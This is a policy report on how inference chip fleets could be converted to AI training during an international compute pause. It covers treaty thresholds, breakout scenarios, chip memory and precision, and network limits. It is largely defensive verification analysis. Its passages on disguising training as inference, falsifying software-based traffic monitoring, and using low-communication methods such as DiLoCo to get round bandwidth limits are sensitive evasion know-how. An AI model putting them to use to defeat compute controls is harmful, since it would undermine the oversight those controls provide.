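# Converting inference chips to training during an AI compute pause: capacity, speed and change over time

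## What a compute pause leaves running, and what breakout means

A compute pause is an agreement or law that stops or caps the training of new AI models by controlling the chips that training needs and how their owners use them. Researchers and policy groups have drafted several, and most would let existing models keep serving customers, which takes a great many chips. Many of those chips can also train models. A government or company that left or broke the agreement would therefore start with a large stock of chips already installed, powered and cooled. How much protection a pause gives depends partly on the size of that stock and how long its owner would need to convert it to training.

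### Training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. To run the model, a chip converts the input text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This calculation is called a forward pass. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

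Training starts with the same forward pass, on text whose next token the training program already has. The program measures how far the prediction was from the true token. It then works back through the layers, last to first, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. This stage is the backward pass, and the resulting numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. Another program, the optimizer, uses the gradient to shift all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A large training run repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, so training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as processing it in inference.

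No single machine could process so much text in a reasonable time, so developers run many copies of the model in parallel, each on its own slice of the text. The copies would diverge if each learned only from its own slice, so after every step they average their gradients and all apply the same update. For a model with a trillion weights, one gradient at one byte per weight comes to a terabyte, and a step may last only seconds. Copies that serve users don't exchange gradients. Each receives its own prompts and sends back text, at a few bytes per token. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes the traffic between inference copies as "thin and sparse". A big model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a single copy exchange data constantly even in inference, but most of that traffic can stay inside one rack. Many plans for restricting chips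 to inference rely on this difference in traffic between copies, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits did separate training from inference.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP. Speed is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second when it stores each number in 16 bits, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

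### Two proposals that keep the service

The more restrictive of the two comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training by the number of operations used. Under the draft, a "training run" is any process that optimizes a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

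| Size of run | What begins at this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues give the first and last figures for 16 chips, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. The other times are scaled from those two figures. The times for 10,000 chips also assume a network suitable for training, which an inference fleet may lack.

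None of these limits is high by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. The agreement would deliberately set the ban below existing practice, to leave a margin for better algorithms that get more capability from the same computation.

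The middle row probably matters most for conversion, which means turning chips that serve existing models into a system that trains new or improved ones. The operator of an inference fleet already has trained models, the best of them trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and could improve one of those instead of starting again. The draft therefore sets the limit on such work at a tenth of the limit for training a new model. Even so, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft does not require to be in a monitored facility, could cross that lower limit in about ten weeks.

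Within 120 days, any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Owners would keep their chips and could still run old models under inspection. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for letting the service continue. People have legitimate uses for existing models, and permission to keep running them gives countries a reason to join, since those outside the agreement would find it hard to get chips at all. They acknowledge the risk that a country could break the agreement quickly if the chips stay in place. If the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They accept the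 risk because they expect good verification, backed by the will to enforce, to be enough. Anyone who doubts either should find the case for keeping the chips much weaker.

Their argument also relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to speed the creation of superintelligence much. That judgment is now dated, because the models in service are far stronger. If a model can do a substantial part of AI research by itself, just running it may carry some of the danger that the training ban is meant to prevent. The draft acknowledges this and says governments would then have to control inference too.

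The second proposal is AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, released in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario, meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips run only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that require the leading companies to open their algorithms to outside scrutiny. Semafor reports that the pause lasts a couple of years.

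The two drafts call for restraint of quite different lengths. MIRI's agreement has no end date and might hold for decades. Plan A says a long full stop would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, and it favors using the time gained from the deal to train more capable models slowly and in the open. In its scenario, the world's stock of chips keeps growing meanwhile.

Inference continues throughout Plan A's pause. It would still support existing products and safety research that uses current models, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a blog outline of the scenario. Semafor's columnist argues that present capabilities, with enough data centres, could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a much stricter limit than Plan A's, a blanket ban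 on new models, but would still let companies offer the old ones, reasoning that models already in wide use probably won't contribute to a loss of human control.

As of December 2026 no compute pause is in force, though several groups are urging one or something close to it. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version that would shift computing power from risky automated AI research towards inference. When Plan A came out, Axios' *First look* listed obstacles including a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just come round to AI safety, and tension with China. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

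### Inference-only by design and by rule

Under either plan, a transitional inference service would keep existing models running after the pause begins, until training resumes or the operators wind the service down. People describing such a service tend to call its chips "inference-only", which can mean two things.

A chip is inference-only by design if its hardware makes training impossible or very inefficient, so its owner would have to acquire different chips to train at scale. A chip is inference-only by rule if it could train well but faces an outside obstacle, such as a legal ban, an inspector, a monitoring device or a missing cable. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, so that the chips can serve a model but cannot exchange gradients fast enough to train one with 2025 algorithms. This limit is physical and would slow down a cheater,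 but whoever controls the building can replace the cables.

A restriction by rule lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. While inspectors are on site, a chip that is barred from training may behave the same as one that is poor at training. Once the inspectors leave, the barred chip can be used for training after some work on its network and software, while the other is still poor at it.

### Open and secret breakout

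Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. For inference fleets, it is more useful to define breakout more widely, as a party's move, open or secret, from permitted inference to prohibited training, because a prohibited run involves a specified amount of computation, while nobody knows how much superintelligence would take. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is then the time from the decision to convert until a prohibited model is ready.

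In an open breakout, the party stops pretending to comply. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw lawfully with twelve months' notice, but within that period the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, which leaves it no large clusters to convert. After that it remains exposed to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyber or military action if it works towards superintelligence. The dangerous case is a state that ignores this process, expels the inspectors and keeps the hardware. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Such a state can use every chip it has and refit its data centres openly, but it has little time because other states know what it is doing.

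An agreement can also fail for everyone at once. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, ranks this as the biggest danger of going too slowly. He cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which lasted a few decades until Russia and the United States let the last of them lapse in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. After such a collapse, there might be no coalition left to enforce anything, and each side would have reason to convert its fleet quickly because it expected the other to do the same.

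A party attempting secret breakout, by contrast, has time as long as nobody notices, but it cannot do anything that would look wrong to an inspector. One of its two options is to train on chips it never declared. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In their outline of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

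The other way is to train on the declared chips while appearing to serve users. If the 98.5% figure is right, the declared fleet is about 65 times the size of the hidden one, so a party that diverted a tenth of it would have more than six times the computing power of its entire hidden fleet. To evade any monitoring under the agreement, it would have to train at a pace and with a pattern of traffic that could pass for inference.

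Detection helps a great deal against a secret violator but very little against an open one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and their draft relies on export controls and enforcement for open violations. Measures that slow conversion help against an open breakout because they give other states more time to act.

A state could also prepare secretly and then renounce the agreement openly. While its chips appeared to be running inference as usual, it could spend months writing the training software, assembling the data and buying the network equipment. It could do most of this without touching a monitored chip, and renounce the agreement only when little work remained. Breakout time would have started with the state's decision, but the other parties would start counting at the announcement, so their warning might be much shorter.

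## Which inference chips can train

Most chips that serve AI models today could also train them. Many are the same products used in training clusters, and they run inference only because their owners assigned them to it. The exceptions are chips with very little memory and chips whose model weights are permanently fixed.

Training has five requirements beyond those of inference. The chip must be able to store new values for the weights. Its number formats must be precise enough to record very small changes to them. It needs enough memory for several numbers per weight, whereas inference needs only one. Copies of the model need fast links to share their gradients, and the owner needs software that can run the backward pass. Slow links between racks can also limit a converted fleet, but they depend more on the data center than on the chip.

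### Memory for a trillion weights

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 1 TB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. A system that serves the model needs that much memory, plus room for a cache of intermediate results for the conversations in progress.

A system training the model must hold its training state: the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records. The usual figure of 16 bytes per weight goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. The figure is based on Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

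| Part of the training state | Bytes per weight | For a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of its square, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

Training needs a master copy of the weights because a single update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. In a coarse format, the sum would often round back to the old value and the update would be lost. The optimizer therefore adds each update to the master copy in 32 bits, then makes a new low-precision copy for the next forward pass.

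Nvidia's current racks come close to 16 TB or exceed it. Each joins 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, with 36 conventional processors, or CPUs. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB200 NVL72 has 13.4 TB of GPU memory, which is slightly too little, and the GB300 NVL72 has 20 TB. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia describes as in full production, has 20.7 TB. The CPUs add 17 TB in each of the two older racks and up to 54 TB in the newest. That memory is slower, but it is fast enough for the optimizer's records, which the system needs only once per step.

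A run on several racks needs less memory in each rack. Every copy of the model needs its own weights and gradients, which take 4 TB in the table, but the other 12 TB can be split across the copies. With ten copies, one per rack, each rack would hold 4 + 12/10 = 5.2 TB, which fits easily even in a GB200 rack.

Developers have also reduced the 16 bytes per weight. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits each, with no visible loss of quality, while keeping the master weights and gradients in 32 bits. With an 8-bit working copy of the weights, the total is about 13 bytes per weight.

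The 16 TB figure leaves out activations, which can be large. These are the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, on Nvidia H800 chips with 80 GB of memory each. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the weights and gradients took about 6 TB across a group of 256 chips, and the whole training state took about 30 GB per chip. The activations did not fit in the remaining memory, so Moonshot recalculated some of them when the backward pass needed them, compressed others to 8 bits and moved the rest to the CPUs' memory. In small runs, it could also move some of the optimizer's records to the CPUs' memory.

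An inference fleet of GPUs usually has this much memory already, because it needs room for the conversation cache. Somala notes in *Ban the H20* that this cache can outgrow the weights in long conversations. An owner who stopped serving users could clear the cache and use the space for the training state. Memory is therefore a weak barrier for GPUs, though it rules out some other chip designs.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

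A trained model still works when its numbers are coarsely rounded, so chip designers have devoted more and more circuitry to low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia lists the training speed of the Rubin GPU in its newest rack as 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. If training needed 16 bits throughout, someone converting a fleet of inference chips to training could not use most of that speed.

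DeepSeek-V3 removed most of the doubt about training at 8 bits. Its developers ran the three large multiplications in each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, at 8 bits, and kept sensitive parts such as attention and the output layer at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens each, the loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. The H800 added up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek used software to move the partial sums to 32-bit registers every 128 elements.

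Training with 4-bit numbers is harder. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a number can take only fifteen distinct values, and each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that adjusts the range those values cover. Ordinary rounding would turn every gradient below a certain size into zero, and such errors can build up over a long run. One remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average.

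With this and other techniques, Nvidia scaled 4-bit pretraining from a model of 12 billion weights to one of 120 billion in under a year. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training the smaller model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run, though it did slightly worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the larger model, which was pretrained with a corpus of 25 trillion tokens.

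The largest case, reported in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), is a model with 550 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. To check quality, the developers copied the model at three points in the run, switched each copy entirely to 16 bits and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. The run became unstable at one stage, but switching to 16 bits did not fix this, so the number format was probably not the cause.

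None of these models trained in 4 bits alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept the last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the embeddings and several other parts at higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested how necessary this is, using the best combination of techniques they found. With every layer in 4 bits, a model of 8 billion weights trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged (its error grew instead of shrinking). With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, the model completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit run.

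Agrusa and colleagues found that even the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so anyone in a hurry could approve a 4-bit recipe after a quick trial and have it fail later in training. A cautious party could train in 8 bits instead, at half the peak speed on a Rubin. Most of the 4-bit evidence also comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, although it has released the weights and the training recipe for outsiders to examine.

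4-bit hardware can also be used in reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 model generates these attempts directly with 4-bit weights. Only the training steps that follow need a backward pass, for which the 4-bit weights convert to 8 bits without loss.

Number format now prevents few chips from training, though it would still stop a chip that could do only 4-bit arithmetic. These results help little if a chip is short of memory, because the master weights and much of the other training state remain in 16 or 32 bits.

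### General-purpose chips that serve models

Today's hardware falls into four classes, according to what an owner would need in order to convert it.

| Class | Examples | What conversion would take |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips that serve models | Nvidia H100, H800, B200 and Rubin | Training software and data, and in some buildings a faster network |
| Chips tuned for inference | Nvidia H20; inference chips from Google and Amazon | The same, with more chips or more time for a given run |
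| Chips that depend on small on-chip memory | Groq 3 LPU | For large models, replacement in practice |
| Chips with a model fixed in the circuits | Taalas | Newly manufactured chips |

The H800 is a well-documented example of a general-purpose chip that can do both training and inference. The first American restrictions on AI chips for China set thresholds for arithmetic speed and link speed, and Nvidia stayed within them by selling the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it stockpiled H800s before the United States banned their export in 2023.

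DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At six operations per active weight per token, the main stage took 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in that stage, roughly a third of an H100's 16-bit peak or a sixth of its 8-bit peak.

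With such low-bandwidth links, traffic between servers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic if DeepSeek's engineers had not adapted the training. They rearranged the work so that the chips calculated while data was in transit, sent each token to at most four servers, and set aside part of every chip to manage the traffic. The restriction made training less convenient, but it did not keep DeepSeek from producing a model comparable to the leading closed ones of the time.

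DeepSeek has also served V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists the links between those servers at 400 gigabits per second, equal to the 50 gigabytes per second that DeepSeek reports for its training cluster. Even serving V3 requires such links, because DeepSeek spreads one unit for processing prompts over 32 chips in four servers. DeepSeek would have needed little beyond the software and data it already had to convert that fleet to training. A fleet that serves smaller models, each within a single server, might have a much slower network.

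Training takes fewer chips if they are newer. A Korean government project planned its 688-billion-weight model around 512 Nvidia B200s (about seven racks' worth) and about 70 days of training, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). If the chips averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation but used four times as many chips.

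A single Vera Rubin rack could, in principle, do such a run. Its 8-bit peak for training is 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At a sixth of peak, the utilisation DeepSeek achieved, it would match DeepSeek-V3's total in about six months and pass 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft bans all training, in about eight weeks. The training state would fit in the rack's memory, and gradients would never have to leave the rack. This estimate is rough, and utilisation is the least certain part because a much faster chip may not keep its arithmetic units as busy. Even at half that speed, the run would finish within a year.

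### Chips tuned for inference

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and cached results from memory. Somala puts utilisation of the arithmetic units at about 10% during this work, compared with 30 to 50% in training. A chip designer can therefore cut arithmetic capacity substantially without much harm to inference, provided the memory stays fast.

Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, follows the same pattern. Its peak 16-bit speed is about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly a seventh that of the H100, which the United States barred from sale to China. But Somala lists more memory for the H20 (96 GB, against 80 GB for the usual H100) and faster memory (4.0 TB per second, against 3.4). As a result, the H20 generates tokens about 20% faster than the H100.

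The export rules in force when the H20 appeared allowed its sale to China because they restricted chips mainly by their arithmetic speed. By 2025 there were about a million H20s in China and another 1.3 million on order, according to IFP, which urged the US government to stop the sales. IFP conceded that the chip is not particularly fast at training. Its main argument was that developers now use inference to improve models, by generating training data and attempts for reinforcement learning.

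There is also some evidence of conventional training on H20s. In November 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a model that scored well against others of its day. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a statement in the model's documentation that Tencent trained it on H20s. The paper also examines the training code, which uses 16-bit arithmetic, fast links between eight-chip servers, and DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library that divides the training state among many chips.

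From the code alone, Gupta and colleagues could narrow the hardware down only to a few recent Nvidia data-centre chips, including the H100. The identification of the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement, and a Chinese company had an obvious reason to name a chip it could lawfully buy. IFP was more cautious and wrote that Tencent may have used H20s. Still, nothing in the code conflicts with Tencent's statement, and no known feature of the H20 would prevent such a run.

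The drawback of training on H20s is the number needed. Matching an H100 cluster's peak speed requires about seven times as many H20s, with proportionally more floor space and network ports. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which would mean far fewer extra chips, but that figure does not fit the H20's peak arithmetic speed.

However, the H20's large memory helps hold the training state. Because its arithmetic speed is modest, it also sits idle less often while data loads, so it should achieve a good share of its low peak. China also has many H20s. If 10,000 of them, or 1% of the number IFP counted in China, averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak, they could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about two months.

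In 2025, soon after IFP's proposal appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the American government considered H20 exports a breach of its rules on supercomputers. In August the administration lifted the restrictions in return for 15% of the revenue. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* disputes the argument that sales would make Chinese developers depend on American technology. It compares a chip to a generator rather than a power company, because the maker has no control over how the chip is used after the sale. For a pause, this lack of control implies that the label "inference chip" offers little protection if the chip's owner wants to use it for training.

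Google and Amazon design inference chips. Google's eighth-generation TPU, from 2026, has separate training and inference versions, and Amazon has sold Inferentia alongside its training chip, Trainium. There is much less public evidence about how well the inference chips would train, but they store weights in rewritable memory, and the companies' training chips are used for leading models. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic, according to Just Security, optimizes its training for Trainium while also using TPUs and Nvidia chips. Amazon's software kit covers both of its chips. Both companies therefore probably already have much of the software needed for the backward pass. The inference chips could probably still train after a conversion, though they would be slower.

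Software is a bigger obstacle for a party that has only served models on a given chip. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites a 2025 press report that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. The paper also cites reports that DeepSeek later trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. If these reports are right, a capable team needed a long time to get training to work on hardware that already ran inference, but eventually succeeded.

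### Chips with small on-chip memory

Groq's chips hold the model in SRAM, memory built into the chip next to the arithmetic circuits. The chip can read SRAM much faster than a GPU can read the separate memory stacks beside it, which suits token-by-token generation. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip has little of it. The hardware site Hashrate Index lists about 500 MB for each Groq 3 LPU, a chip that works alongside Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. A Rubin has 288 GB in its memory stacks.

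| Memory needed | Groq 3 LPUs | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, to serve a trillion weights at 8 bits | 2,000 | 4 |
| 16 TB, to hold the training state | 32,000 | 56 |

These counts leave out the conversation cache and the activations. Training a large model on Groq chips would thus take tens of thousands of them just to hold the training state. It would also require training software for a chip designed for inference. Such a chip is inference-only by design, at least for large models. A model with a billion weights has a training state of only 16 GB, which would fit on 32 chips.

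A data centre with Groq chips may still be able to train models. Nvidia offers Groq racks as companions to the Vera Rubin rack, and a converter could use the Vera Rubin GPUs. An inspector would have to look at the whole installation, because counting the Groq chips would show only how much of it could not be converted.

Cerebras chips can train models, though they also rely on SRAM for speed. Each chip is made from an entire silicon wafer. Ríos and colleagues note that Cerebras trained its own family of models, Cerebras-GPT, on its chips. It can do so because its training systems keep the weights in separate memory units and stream them to the wafer as the calculation proceeds. OpenAI has agreed to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras chips between 2026 and 2028, all for inference, according to Gasgoo's *End of Training "Arms Race"*.

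Cerebras hardware is therefore closer to the general-purpose class. An installation set up for inference might lack the external memory units, and its owner would then have to buy and connect them. The demonstration is also modest, since Cerebras-GPT came out in 2023 and its largest model has 13 billion weights. Ríos and colleagues report that hardware from SambaNova, another maker of alternative AI chips, has similarly been used to train a chatbot called BLOOMChat. For an inspector, whether a chip can use a larger external memory matters as much as the size of its on-chip memory.

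### Chips with the model in the circuits

The start-up Taalas goes further and builds a particular model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip does not need to fetch them from memory. The chip cannot be used to train the model, even if other hardware computes the gradients, because its weights cannot be changed. Such a chip might include a little rewritable memory for small adjustments, but not enough to train a new model.

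Fixed-model chips are the only one of the four classes that software and rewiring cannot convert to training. An owner would need different chips to train, and would have to have new ones manufactured to serve an improved model. Fixed-model chips could still generate text for other machines to learn from, so a rule that let an owner keep them alongside chips that can train would not remove the risk entirely.

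### How the installed base divides

No published statistics break down installed chips by these classes. The nearest covers only shipments in China in 2024, when inference cards made up 57.6% of data-centre accelerators and training cards 33%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Gasgoo. The labels are also a poor guide to what the chips can do. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. If IDC counted these as inference cards, a large part of that 57.6% could be used for training.

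As a rough estimate, general-purpose and inference-tuned chips together probably supply well over nine-tenths of the computing power in today's inference fleets. OpenAI's Cerebras order is among the largest for an alternative design, but its 750 megawatts over three years is small if AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, and Cerebras hardware can train anyway. The Groq 3 is new and Taalas is a start-up, so neither is likely to supply much yet. The split between general-purpose and inference-tuned chips is uncertain and probably differs a good deal between the United States and China. If a pause began now, nearly all of the fleet could be used for training, though that share could fall during a long pause if owners replaced their GPUs with more specialised chips.

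## How much the network between racks slows converted training

Nearly all of today's inference chips can train, but a large run needs many racks working on the same model, and the links between racks in an inference fleet may be slow. AI data centres usually have a fast backend network, which carries gradients between racks during training, and an ordinary frontend network, which carries prompts, answers and model files. An owner who converts a fleet might still have both networks, only the frontend, or a frontend with a strict speed limit. Training loses little speed if both networks are in place, but a strict limit might slow it by a factor of ten or a hundred, though nobody has published a test at the relevant scale.

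### What the copies exchange

During ordinary training, the copies of a model average their gradients at every step, in an exchange called an all-reduce. A gradient has one number per weight, however much text went into it, so each copy has to send and receive at least as much data as the model contains. Without the exchange, training would produce many different models, each trained on a fraction of the text, and averaging them at the end would generally not produce a good one. Copies that serve users don't need a comparable exchange, because their weights stay fixed.

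Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin, in their July 2026 study for MIRI, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between nodes as inference does, where a node is the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight its gradient is 1.34 TB. If a training step takes ten seconds and each node both sends and receives a gradient, the traffic averages 2 × 1.34 / 10 = 0.27 TB per second, on the order of 10^11 bytes. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each processing up to 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. That gives 72 × 10,000 × 2, or about 1.4 million bytes per second, on the order of 10^6.

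In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found an even wider gap for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In groups of 128 H100s, training it would take 131 GB per second in each direction and inference 85 KB per second, a ratio of 1.5 million. The two estimates differ mostly in their inference figures. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 300 tokens per chip per second, based on Meta's report, whereas newer systems can reach 10,000. Both calculations are rough, but the gap is so wide that a tenfold error in either would hardly matter.

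### Removing only the backend network

Gradients normally travel over the backend network. Removing that network may do little by itself to keep a fleet from training, because the frontend network is also fast.

Suppose each of a rack's 72 GPUs has a 400-gigabit-per-second backend port, the speed of the links in DeepSeek's H800 servers. The rack can then send 3.6 TB per second (72 × 50 GB) through those ports. A frontend with one port of the same speed for every four GPUs can send a quarter as much, 0.9 TB per second. This ratio is only indicative because it varies between buildings.

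A model with a trillion weights has a 2 TB gradient at 16 bits. In a common form of all-reduce, each rack sends nearly twice that, about 4 TB, which would take 1.1 seconds on the backend and 4.4 seconds on the frontend. If the arithmetic takes ten seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange, a step lasts 11.1 seconds using the backend and 14.4 seconds using the frontend, so losing the backend would cut training to 77% of its former speed. The chips could avoid much of this loss by sending gradients during the backward pass, which finishes the last layers first, instead of waiting for it to end.

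The frontend could be slower than this, because its upper switches may carry much less than all the racks below them could send at once. If they carried only a quarter of that traffic, the exchange would take about 18 seconds and training would run at 40% of its speed with the backend, again assuming that communication doesn't overlap with computation. An owner could recover part of the lost speed by sending gradients in 8 bits, and most of the rest with the low-communication methods described below.

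The other difficulty affects older servers with eight chips each. A large model does not fit in one of them, so each copy spans many servers, and traffic within a copy also crosses the network. When DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, and careful scheduling let the two run at the same time. On a network a quarter as fast, the traffic would take about four times as long as the arithmetic, and training would slow to about a quarter of its speed unless the engineers found a better way to divide the model. Racks of 72 chips mostly avoid this problem because a whole copy fits inside one.

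To slow training much more than this, someone would have to limit the frontend as well.

### An experiment with a strict limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested such a limit on a small scale. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Each server had two A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps. They then fine-tuned a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Their software split the weights across both servers, so it had to send both weights and gradients over the link. For inference, they ran a language model with 70 billion weights, an image generator and a video generator.

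Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second during training and about 10 KB per second during text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB per second, which would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video inference all stayed under it. Images came closest, with peaks of around 700 KB per second, while video took so long to compute that its traffic was lighter. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that.

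Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a test on four chips can establish little. Their models fitted on one or two GPUs, whereas a production service may spread one copy of a model over dozens. DeepSeek's unit for processing prompts, for example, covers 32 chips in four servers, and limiting traffic between those servers would cripple it. The limit would have to apply only to traffic entering or leaving each complete copy, so the chips running that copy could still train together. The monitoring ran entirely in software on machines that the monitored party controls, so a competent programmer could falsify the readings. It sampled traffic every 15 seconds and covered only the main network connection. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which needs less traffic between copies than ordinary training, or LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the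 rest unchanged.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training is a bigger threat to any such limit. In this approach, groups of chips train separately and exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. The best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), dates from 2023.

1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own slice of the text for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 30 to 500, using an ordinary optimizer. It exchanges nothing with the other groups during this time.
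3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, summarises everything it has learned in the round.
4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the starting weights. It also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which improves the result noticeably over plain averaging. All groups then begin the next round from the new weights.

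With 100 steps per round, the groups exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. Their copies of the model diverge during a round, which limits how long a round can be.

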